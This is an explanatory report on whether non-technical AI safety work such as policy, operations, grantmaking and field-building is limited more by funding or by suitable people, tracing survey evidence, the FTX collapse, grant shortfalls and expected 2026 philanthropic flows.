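# Are non-technical AI safety roles short of money or of people, and what is one more of them worth?

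## What are non-technical AI safety roles, and what does it mean to call them funding-constrained?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Its best-known part is technical research, in which people study how models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to oversee them. A non-technical role is one whose main product is not technical research. People in these roles brief legislators, keep the accounts, run training courses and decide which projects get grants.

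Philanthropists fund many of these roles, and many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Since about 2015, people in and around the movement have argued over whether AI safety is short of money or of suitable people. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to donate or change careers. A well-paid professional may do more good by donating if organisations are turning away good candidates because they lack money, but more by applying for a role if the money is going unspent.

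### The jobs

Policy researchers work out what governments and companies should do about AI. For example, a researcher at a think tank might follow the Chinese AI industry and write memos on it for officials. Advocates try to get policy ideas adopted. In 2026 *Jobs*, an online board for AI safety vacancies, listed a junior associate role at The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington. It also listed a senior communications job, head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, for someone with at least ten years' experience.

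Operations staff keep an organisation running by managing contracts, paying salaries and coordinating recruitment. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, advertised for a chief of staff to help lead a 15-person operations team that handles finance, law, personnel, offices, events and computer security. It planned to expand the team to more than 20 during 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly three years, divides operations work into two kinds. "Hard ops" is specialist support such as finance or law, and employers can usually hire for it from outside the field. "Soft ops" is work such as programme management, which requires someone who already knows the field.

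Research managers are harder to classify as technical or non-technical, because they oversee technical research but contribute to it mostly by coaching, planning and sorting out problems. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of the research training programme MATS, calls this job a substantial bottleneck because it requires some familiarity with the research as well as interpersonal skill and management experience. Zurek adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher.

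Grantmakers investigate proposals and decide, or advise on, which ones get money. A typical employer is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Zurek estimates that it probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Zurek also cites Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, for a figure of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

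Field-building is work that enlarges or improves the field itself. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* gives fellowships, career guidance, university groups, conferences and shared offices as examples. A programme manager who helps choose a fellowship's participants and find them mentors is a field-builder, but is also doing soft ops. The families overlap a good deal, and one employee of a small organisation may belong to three of them.

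### How many people do this work?

The best count comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical ones. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool. For each one, he looked at the team page on its website, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" in the LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Where only part of an organisation works on AI safety, he guessed the fraction too. The non-technical total is about 500 in his text and 489 in his table, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty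 in each row.

More important for non-technical work, McAleese sorted organisations, not jobs. Adding up his non-technical table by category gives 223 people at governance organisations, 161 at research organisations, 79 at advocacy organisations and 26 at a few others. The table has no category for operations, communications, grantmaking or field-building, and it lists Open Philanthropy as a research organisation with 15 staff. MATS and two shared offices that run their own programmes, Constellation and LISA, are in the technical table with 48 people between them, although much of their work is field-building. An accountant at a technical laboratory is either counted as technical or left out.

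Readers of the post found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and pointed out that many academics and Chinese groups do relevant work without the "AI safety" label. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the risks in question. The non-technical table lists ten governance staff each for OpenAI and DeepMind and none for Anthropic. One LessWrong commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the present technical count might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. That inference is shaky, because part of the revision came from a new model that assumes each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was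 founded. For the same reason, his estimate of 30 percent annual growth in non-technical staff deserves little weight.

No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist. After searching in late April of that year, Zurek listed a reasonably reliable headcount of researchers, operators and field-builders among the things somebody ought to publish. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* says the 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates "a few thousand people", without showing a calculation. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident from his knowledge of the organisations that thousands rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He also mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours had commissioned but not published. The two opinions come from closely connected people, so they hardly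 count as separate evidence.

For a column published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search public profiles and websites for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, but did not separate technical from non-technical staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low and declined to give their own. McAleese's two tables together have just over 100 people at those three companies, but Glass.ai counted much more broadly, including temporary fellows, participants in bug-hunting schemes and people who work on chatbots' effects on mental health.

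So "about 500" is best read as a very rough estimate of the staff of organisations that do mainly non-technical work. The number of people in non-technical roles could be much higher. Charitable donations also don't pay for all of the 500, since more than a fifth work for OpenAI, DeepMind or one of three public bodies: the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government office may well be short of money, but philanthropists can seldom do much about that.

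### What a constraint is

Work is funding-constrained if more money would let it grow at nearly its present quality. It is talent-constrained if the organisation doing it has or could get the money to grow, but cannot find people who meet its standards. Both terms describe what limits further growth, whatever the organisation's current funds, so an organisation with $200,000 in the bank may be talent-constrained, as may one with $20 million.

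Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money that an organisation or a whole field can spend in a given time without a large fall in quality. Grantmaking capacity is the amount that the available grantmakers can investigate and award well. A field might have plenty of absorptive capacity but little grantmaking capacity, in which case good projects wait for funding while donors' money goes unspent.

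One of these conditions often causes another. For example, a growing institute without a head of operations cannot make good use of a big grant, so a donor sees low absorptive capacity, even though the cause is one unfilled post. Zurek argues that filling this post may let an organisation hire several more researchers, since somebody has to run the recruitment and build the systems that a larger staff needs.

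Something similar happens between a funder and its applicants. Zurek reports that Hazell thinks grantmaking teams are so stretched that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. When nobody at a foundation has time to read a charity's proposal, the charity will truthfully say that it needs money and the foundation that it needs staff.

Organisations also differ in whether they are short of money or people, so calling "AI safety" as a whole funding-constrained or talent-constrained hides that variation. According to Zurek, constraints on Coefficient Giving's positioning keep it from funding whole groups of projects, and because one foundation supplies so much of the money, applicants outside its remit have few other funders to approach. Many fellowships, however, admit fewer people than they have room for, even though their acceptance rates can fall below 3 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling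 organisations making AI go well* reports that many employers plan to grow quickly on rising philanthropic funding but often struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers.

### One vacancy, several diagnoses

It can be unclear whether even a single post is funding-constrained or talent-constrained. For example, a policy institute might advertise for a head of operations at $120,000 a year, get 300 applications, and find that none meets its bar. Its director might conclude that the institute is talent-constrained. But there might be a finance director across town who has never heard of the institute, would easily meet the bar, and would take the job at $200,000.

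Whether the institute is short of people or of money depends on what it could pay and what it would be willing to pay.

If the institute has $120,000 for the post and no donor will add to that, it is short of money. Another $80,000 a year would fill the job with no loss of quality, so the role meets the definition of funding-constrained. The 300 failed applications show only who applies at a salary of $120,000. If the institute instead has ample reserves and would gladly pay $200,000, it lacks neither money nor a suitable person. It has set the wrong salary or looked in the wrong place, and should be able to fill the job once it realizes this.

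An employer that could pay enough to fill a post but chooses not to is harder to classify. Suppose five colleagues of similar rank also earn $120,000 and would expect their pay to rise to $200,000 too. Hiring the outsider then costs $200,000 for her and $400,000 for their raises, or $600,000 a year for one more member of staff. More money would still fill the post, but the director may reasonably decide that $600,000 would do more good elsewhere. Employers in this position usually call themselves talent-constrained, and a critic who says they should simply pay more is overlooking the five raises. The critic has a better point if the only obstacle is a feeling that charities shouldn't pay such high salaries.

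If the finance director would refuse at any salary, because she doubts that the risk is real or does not want to leave a secure career, the institute is short of people in the plain sense. Money may still help later, if somebody spends it on a training programme that produces suitable candidates in two years. A shortage of people this year can therefore result from too little funding some years ago.

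Whether an employer can fill a post depends as much on its hiring standard as on the salary. If the institute insists on someone who already knows the AI safety world, it rules out nearly everyone with long experience of running organisations. Dropping that requirement might fill the post at $120,000, though the hire may or may not be worse. An employer's claim that it cannot find anyone is therefore incomplete unless it states the salary and the hiring standard.

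### Telling the constraints apart

The most direct sign that an organisation lacks people is a post it has budgeted for but cannot fill. For the reasons just given, an outsider would want to know the salary, the length of the search and whether the employer ever raised its offer. Zurek points out that when a director leaves and no successor is found, a researcher may take over out of duty, so the post looks filled from outside. A shortage of money can be hidden too, because an organisation does not advertise a post it has no money for, and a funding-constrained employer may therefore show no vacancies.

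By contrast, good proposals that funders reject for lack of money suggest a shortage of funding. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes three turns as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme that supports AI safety work among other things. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many from organisations growing beyond what the fund could support. This is one person's judgement of one fund's applicants, but he was assessing them for the funder and had no obvious reason to flatter them. He also writes that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even though he worked well over the required hours. The fund was therefore short of both money and time to assess applications in the same round. A list of rejected applicants would not show which shortage was responsible,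 unless the funder also recorded which proposals it judged good but could not afford and which it never examined properly.

Unspent grants suggest a limit on absorptive capacity. If an organisation received money for four new posts and has filled only one a year later, more money will probably not speed up its hiring. A large bank balance alone is weak evidence, because a prudent charity keeps a reserve in case it loses its main donor. Zurek's closest evidence to unspent grants is the unfilled fellowship places, which come from Zurek's own research, unpublished at the time. A programme may also leave places empty because its selectors are too strict or too rushed to recognise good applicants, rather than because there are too few.

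Another measure is how much an employer would pay for a better hire. If the imaginary institute would choose an excellent head of operations, working at the advertised salary, over a gift of $500,000, then people are scarcer than money there. Hiring surveys have asked real organisations questions like this, but respondents don't have to give up any money, so what employers do is better evidence. An employer that reports a desperate shortage but spends a year advertising the job at $120,000 either cannot pay more or does not value the hire as highly as it claims.

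Following an organisation after a large, unexpected grant would be even more informative. If within a year it has hired people about as good as its existing staff, a lack of money was limiting its hiring. If most of the grant is unspent and the same posts are still open at a higher salary, something other than money was limiting it.

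## How has the balance between money and people been judged since 2015?

### The case for talent gaps

In November 2015, Benjamin Todd argued in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that the effective altruism movement was thinking too much about money. Many members were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, but Todd argued that most of the causes they supported had a greater need for people with particular skills. His test was whether adding a paid worker with some skill would produce much more progress than donating that worker's salary.

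Todd's evidence on AI safety was brief and mostly about research. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had just raised large grants and might not find enough talented researchers to use them. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had then added $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. Outsiders could not check his remark about billionaires. The Open Philanthropy grant is better evidence, because the foundation had billions to give and had reviewed the proposals.

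Todd expected the shortage of people to get worse over the next two to five years. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and he thought donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. He saw nothing that would increase the number of workers as fast. He was right about Open Philanthropy. Its grants grew from about $30 million a year to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, according to his later 80,000 Hours article, *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). On smaller donors, the article reports only that several groups had more than doubled their giving in five years.

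### The price of a recent hire

Todd had suggested asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires, and 80,000 Hours did so. Its *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people from Open Philanthropy and AI safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also from animal and poverty charities. Three of the 38 worked for 80,000 Hours itself. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the next survey, which 37 people from a similar list of organisations answered, about two-thirds of those invited.

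In 2018, managers were asked to imagine that a typical recent hire, senior or junior, had to stop working for them or anyone else for three years, and to say how much money they would need today to be indifferent to the loss. Between 23 and 27 people answered each part of the question in each year.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, mean | $8,200,000 | $7,400,000 |
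| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1,300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1,000,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

The senior median tripled in a year while the mean fell, so neither is a stable measurement. 80,000 Hours first published the 2017 senior mean as $7.6 million, and more than half of that came from a single answer. The question also changed, from imagining a hire who became available three years late in 2017 to imagining the loss of someone the employer had already trained in 2018, which should be a greater loss.

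Answers to other questions also suggested that people were scarcer than money, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 2018 respondents rated their organisations 2.8 for talent constraint and 1.5 for funding constraint. In 2017, 18 respondents estimated how much more good they could do with twice the funding or twice the pool of applicants. The averages were 36 percent for funding and 48 percent for applicants, a smaller gap than one would expect from a group that valued a senior colleague at millions of dollars.

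Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why organisations that valued their staff so highly hired slowly and turned away people who seemed qualified. In reply, 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) conceded that managers had put a price on people they had already found, trained and come to trust. A new hire would take senior staff's time and might not work out, and an organisation with fewer than 30 staff could absorb only a few newcomers a year. The staff member who wrote the valuation question said its framing was "probably a mistake".

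The answers also depend on what the employer would do with the money. Suppose a hire does work that would normally cost $200,000 to replace, but the charity already has so much cash that an extra dollar would do only a fifth as much good as usual. Its director would then need $1 million to make up for losing the hire. That figure would reflect how much cash the charity has as much as how good the hire is. Respondents could have avoided this by imagining that they passed the money on to another charity, but 80,000 Hours thought that they often didn't. They had also answered quickly, and some may have remembered the previous year's published figures.

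80,000 Hours still thought the numbers useful to someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give. One commenter objected that most of the cost of training a new employee and learning to trust them comes after the offer, and that a donor imposes no such cost. The organisation replied that the employer had perhaps already incurred half the costs by then, but accepted that the figures were still inflated for someone choosing at that point.

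80,000 Hours later added warnings to the survey article against using the numbers to make career decisions. In April 2019 it also tried to clear up confusion about the phrase "talent gaps", and said that naming the specific skills a field lacked was more useful. The surveys remain decent evidence that these leaders, when asked, put people ahead of money, but they don't reliably show how far ahead.

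### The operations bottleneck

In March 2018, the 80,000 Hours article *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018) placed operations among the highest-impact roles in the effective altruism and existential risk communities.

The survey evidence for this was thin. In 2017, ten respondents said their own organisation would need more operations staff, compared with 20 for generalist researchers and 15 for managers. The dollar values did not separate operations from other jobs, so 80,000 Hours asked two people who hired operations staff for estimates. One of them, Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Most of the other evidence came from interviews with a dozen people who had worked in operations, and who may have been inclined to overrate its importance.

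The argument is more persuasive than the numbers. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, argues that one excellent operations manager makes many colleagues more productive, and that the need grows quickly when an organisation goes from five staff to 30. In 80,000 Hours' experience, hiring from the private sector often failed because newcomers who did not share the movement's aims judged priorities differently and tended to leave sooner. Effective altruism also attracted philosophers and software engineers more readily than administrators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre added that universities fix the salaries of project managers, who could earn more in business for similar work. His centre was therefore short of suitable people partly because it could not match business salaries.

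In the June 2018 survey, operations rose to the top of the list. Twenty respondents named it as a need of their own organisation and 21 as a need of the whole community. These answers only weakly confirm the article, because it had come out three months earlier and several organisations whose staff had contributed to it also took part in the survey.

By 2020, 80,000 Hours considered the need for operations staff less urgent. It explained in a note on the article that more people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and that employers were finding it easier to hire from outside the community. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, leaving fewer open posts and more competition for each. After funding grew again, 80,000 Hours added that the growth of 2021 and 2022 had increased the need for operations staff.

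Employers experienced the cycle differently. In early 2022 a member of Open Philanthropy's hiring staff said that other organisations asked for referrals for operations roles more often than for any other kind. But a recruiter who had hired for remote organisations since about 2018 had never noticed a shortage. One early vacancy drew at least 50 applications worth reading, and later ones regularly drew more than 100. The recruiter suspected that the employers struggling to hire were those that insisted on an office in San Francisco or London.

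### Twenty applications and no offer

In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (early 2019), a pseudonymous German medical graduate described the same job market from an applicant's side. The graduate reports 20 applications in 12 months, none of which led to an offer. They took the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and the graduate was paid for test tasks in only four cases. The graduate had ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students in Germany and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

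At least six of the 20 posts were in operations, project management or similar support, the kind of job that 80,000 Hours had called a bottleneck the year before. The applicant reached the final stage for four of those six, including a two-day trial for a chief of staff role and an in-person trial for head of research operations at an Oxford institute. Unless these employers hired nobody, they had apparently found at least one other candidate they preferred.

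One applicant's account is limited evidence, and people who get the first job they apply for rarely write about it. Another applicant replied with a log from 2018. They had spent at least 101 hours on applications and been rejected by several organisations, but had won a place on a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. But the first applicant knew several other people with excellent records who had applied for five or more jobs and been rejected every time.

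A commenter on the October 2018 post had already suggested how the employers' and applicants' complaints could both be true. Organisations would hire nearly anyone who met their very high standard for senior posts, such as running a research group or an operations department, but they had more good candidates for junior posts than they could supervise. If so, it was a mistake to tell ambitious graduates that the movement was "talent-constrained", because the shortage was of people who could manage them.

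### Forty-six billion dollars, on paper

In July 2021 Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from about $10 billion in 2015, an increase of 37 percent a year. He estimated that there were about 7,400 active members and that their number had recently been growing by 10 to 20 percent a year. He called the gap between money and people a "funding overhang" and illustrated it with what he described as "semi-made-up numbers".

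If a movement has $50 billion and can spend 2 percent of it each year without running down the fund, it has $1 billion a year to spend. If donors employ 30 percent of its 7,500 people at $100,000 each, wages come to $225 million, which leaves $775 million a year with nobody to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, leaves $125 million.

Todd warned that most of his estimates were off the top of his head and that the $46 billion could easily be wrong by $10 billion. The total also covered every cause in the movement, including global health, though he thought money for long-term causes had grown faster. Applicants also couldn't get all of the committed wealth right away. The movement was spending about $420 million a year, and that spending had grown by about 21 percent annually, roughly in line with the number of people. A charity looking for a grant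 in 2021 might therefore not have noticed any overhang.

He concluded that the movement most needed people who could turn money into projects: researchers with ideas for large-scale spending, managers who could carry them out, and grantmakers. He would typically have preferred one more well-suited person in such a role to a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. For supporting staff, including operations specialists, he put the equivalent donation at $400,000 to $4 million a year. These figures are one person's judgments, and he gave no calculation for them. He also estimated that only about 240 supporting posts came up each year for perhaps 1,000 members who were starting out and looking for one, so most of them would have to do something else even when money seemed most plentiful.

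More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried. Todd wrote that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value, but he still expected the overhang to last at least five years. The founders were then giving only millions a year and had no foundation. By 2022 they had one, and its Future Fund had become a major new source of grants. 80,000 Hours recommended the fund to readers as a place to work or apply for money.

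FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned, saying in an open letter quoted by the international development news site Devex that they could no longer "perform our work or process grants". They expected the fund not to honour many of the grants it had already promised (Fortune, 2022). By the end of the month, 80,000 Hours had removed its links to the fund (*Regarding the collapse of FTX*, 2022). 80,000 Hours (2023) later said it regretted having held up Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give.

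Without the FTX money, Todd's total for 2021 would have been about $30 billion, still three times his figure for 2015. By his method, the overhang would have shrunk but not disappeared. This did not help people with unpaid Future Fund grants, because the remaining money belonged to other donors, who had their own priorities and applicants already waiting.

### Good grants with no money behind them

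By 2023 a funder was publicly describing grants it could not afford. The Long-Term Future Fund gives small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, for work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out about $12 million in 327 grants and accepted half of the applications that passed a first screening (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). That spring, unsure of its future income, it put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that met its usual standard.

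In late summer 2023, Linch Zhang appealed for about $2.7 million for the LTFF for the next six months, plus $1.7 million for a sister fund that supports the effective altruism movement (*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*). FTX's collapse may have been only part of the cause, because Open Philanthropy had also stopped guaranteeing the two funds a fixed amount. It was instead offering $2 for every $1 they raised elsewhere, up to $3.5 million each.

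*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) described invented grants, modelled on real applications, to show donors what the fund could support at different levels of income. This protects applicants' privacy, but outsiders cannot judge whether the real proposals were as good as the invented ones. The fund's managers were also raising money when they wrote the descriptions, so they had good reason to choose attractive examples.

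The worst of the shortage was over within weeks. In September Zhang reported that donations and matching had brought in about $3.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, and that neither fund was still very short of money for those six months, though both could use more. In November, *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh 2023) gave further invented examples, based on promising applications from roughly the previous three months that the fund had rejected for lack of money. So the fund had met its target but could still have made more grants that its managers thought worthwhile.

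### From too few applications to too many

Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. He struggled to find worthy ones in the first round, which fits the overhang Todd described, but found plenty in the later two, which fits the Long-Term Future Fund's complaints. This comparison is more useful than most because the same person judged every round, although his standards may have changed.

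Mowshowitz's account covers little about field-building. In 2025 he gave low priority to training programmes and other indirect work because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other donors to favour training. He added that this choice might soon be wrong, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to be able to sell shares and donate the proceeds, which would make it more valuable to have more people and projects ready for the money.

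Judgements about money have therefore gone out of date quickly. Todd expected the overhang to last at least five years, but more than a third of the capital behind it disappeared in 16 months. The Long-Term Future Fund's emergency eased within a few weeks of a public appeal. When a handful of donors supply most of the funds, one bankruptcy, one share sale or one change in a foundation's policy can make last year's description wrong.

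Shortages of people have changed more slowly, because experience takes years to acquire. Managers and people able to lead projects were on the lists of needs in 2017, 2018 and 2021. Shortages have been briefer in jobs that people can enter more quickly. 80,000 Hours reported a shortage in operations in March 2018, said by 2020 that it had eased, and saw the need rising again by 2022. Its own advice helped end the first shortage by sending more applicants to the same employers. A student who read the 2018 article and spent two years preparing for an operations career would have faced more competition for jobs by the time they applied.

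## How much money is there now, and can it be spent well?

The Long-Term Future Fund, which in 2023 could not afford all the grants it thought worthwhile, closed in August 2026. By then other funders were spending far more than it ever had. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiles public figures and estimates for 13 of them, including Manifund itself, a small grantmaking platform. The total is about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

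| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Technical or non-technical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn, for all catastrophic risks | Both, in unknown proportions |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Unknown, no list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Macroscopic | $30m | Up to $100m, for all its causes | Both, probably with much governance |
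| Astralis Foundation | No annual figure | $100m | Mostly non-technical |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Both |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Unknown, no list of grants yet |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Mostly technical, at universities |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Both, mostly individuals and new projects |

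The last column is largely a guess from the funders' stated aims, since few of them label their grants this way.

The 2026 total overstates AI safety money. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, and its biosecurity team alone expected to direct more than $100 million that year, according to a notice in Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 428* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without those two items, about $1.5 billion remains, still more than twice the 2025 total. The 2025 total may be too low, because Coefficient's public database omits some of its AI grants.

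### Who the money comes from

Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total. Its share would fall to about 54 percent in 2026 if every funder met its expectations, but that drop overstates how much the sources of money have diversified. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also paid $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn paid the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026 where donors can give together.

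Much of the new money is also hard to apply for. On 1 November Coefficient was the only one of the five largest funders with an open call for proposals. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the big AI companies or their employees, so it might suit a policy group that wants to be independent of both Coefficient and the industry. But it does not accept unsolicited requests. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. A small charity could therefore find it as hard to raise money as before, even though total funding had more than doubled.

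### Technical research and everything else

Nobody has published a clear split of this money between technical and non-technical work. Coefficient said that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, a figure that combines research with field-building, which is non-technical. The $351 million also seems to include grants missing from Coefficient's database, so subtracting it from the $409 million in the database would not give a reliable figure for policy work.

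The largest grants give the clearest view of technical funding. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. It has also disclosed a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The three grants total about $240 million, all of it for technical work if Resolution's work is technical too. Resolution's grant alone is two and a half times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which 114 organisations shared. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, that grant would pay for 640 people for a year, slightly more than the number of technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count. The real number would be lower, because such groups also spend heavily on computing.

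Coefficient wants to make more grants of this size. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call with no deadline for founders to start new organisations, mainly for technical safety work and the infrastructure around it. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to build an organisation, and from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. The top tier would fund organisations much larger than most that existed in 2025, and each would need someone to run its finances, hiring and offices. Some of this technical money will therefore pay for non-technical jobs, but it isn't possible to tell how much from lists of grants.

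The sums known to be for non-technical work are much smaller. The largest such grant that Manifund mentions is $25.6 million over three years, from Coefficient to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for policy work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. Non-technical work may not get less in total, though, because many small grants can add up and these lists miss some political giving.

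Government spending, which Manifund's totals leave out, is also hard to divide between technical and non-technical work. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million that companies and philanthropists also contribute to. In the United States, the research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. Both programmes pay for technical research. Governments probably spend most of their non-technical money on their own staff, but this is also a guess.

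### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by KQED. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's copy of the same story. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

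Charities cannot yet spend any of this money. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees may not sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The $112 billion paper value of the founders' pledge does not reflect how quickly they plan to give the money away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors, but he thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

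AI safety may also receive only a small part of what they do give. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends its fund for new kinds of giving, and mentions AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company, and that it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Independent safety groups therefore have little reason to count on the $75 billion. Anthropic's employees may be more likely to fund them. Roughly half take part in its donation-matching scheme, although nobody has published how much of that money goes to AI safety.

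The OpenAI Foundation's grants are small compared with its wealth. Olson values its 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Mowshowitz reported in *AI #193* (2026), the stake would be worth about $325 billion. Manifund, citing the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, notes that by late September the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Only some of this money is for AI resilience, which includes protection against biological threats and cyberattacks.

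In a widely read blog post in May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the valuations of the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects roughly $40 billion a year in new spending if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, which he compared to four or five more Gates Foundations. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Berger spoke four months after Ransohoff's post and both estimates depend on the same few share prices.

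Both also assume that donors will give quickly. The founders' pledge, the Anthropic fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake come to about $510 billion at the November valuations. Giving away 5 percent of that a year would provide about $26 billion. Employees and other AI companies would have to supply the other $11 billion to $14 billion, or the big donors would have to give faster.

The estimates cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody has good evidence for what share would go to AI safety. One percent of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, about what Coefficient's database lists for 2025. Five percent would be $2 billion, more than all 13 funders expected to give in 2026.

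The listing may still affect grants before anyone sells a share. Berger said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends". A foundation that expects many new donors in two years has less reason to save its own money until then.

### Thirty to sixty people

In his March 2026 post *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell put the number of grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. They were then directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected this to pass $1 billion soon. If the total for 2026 is about $1.5 billion, each grantmaker is responsible for an average of $25 million to $50 million a year.

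His upper figure was probably the more accurate one by the autumn. Coefficient then had 43 people on its AI grant teams and Longview had ten in its AI programme, though some of them may not investigate grants. Manifund counts about 140 staff across the 13 funders, but that total includes a share of people in operations and communications.

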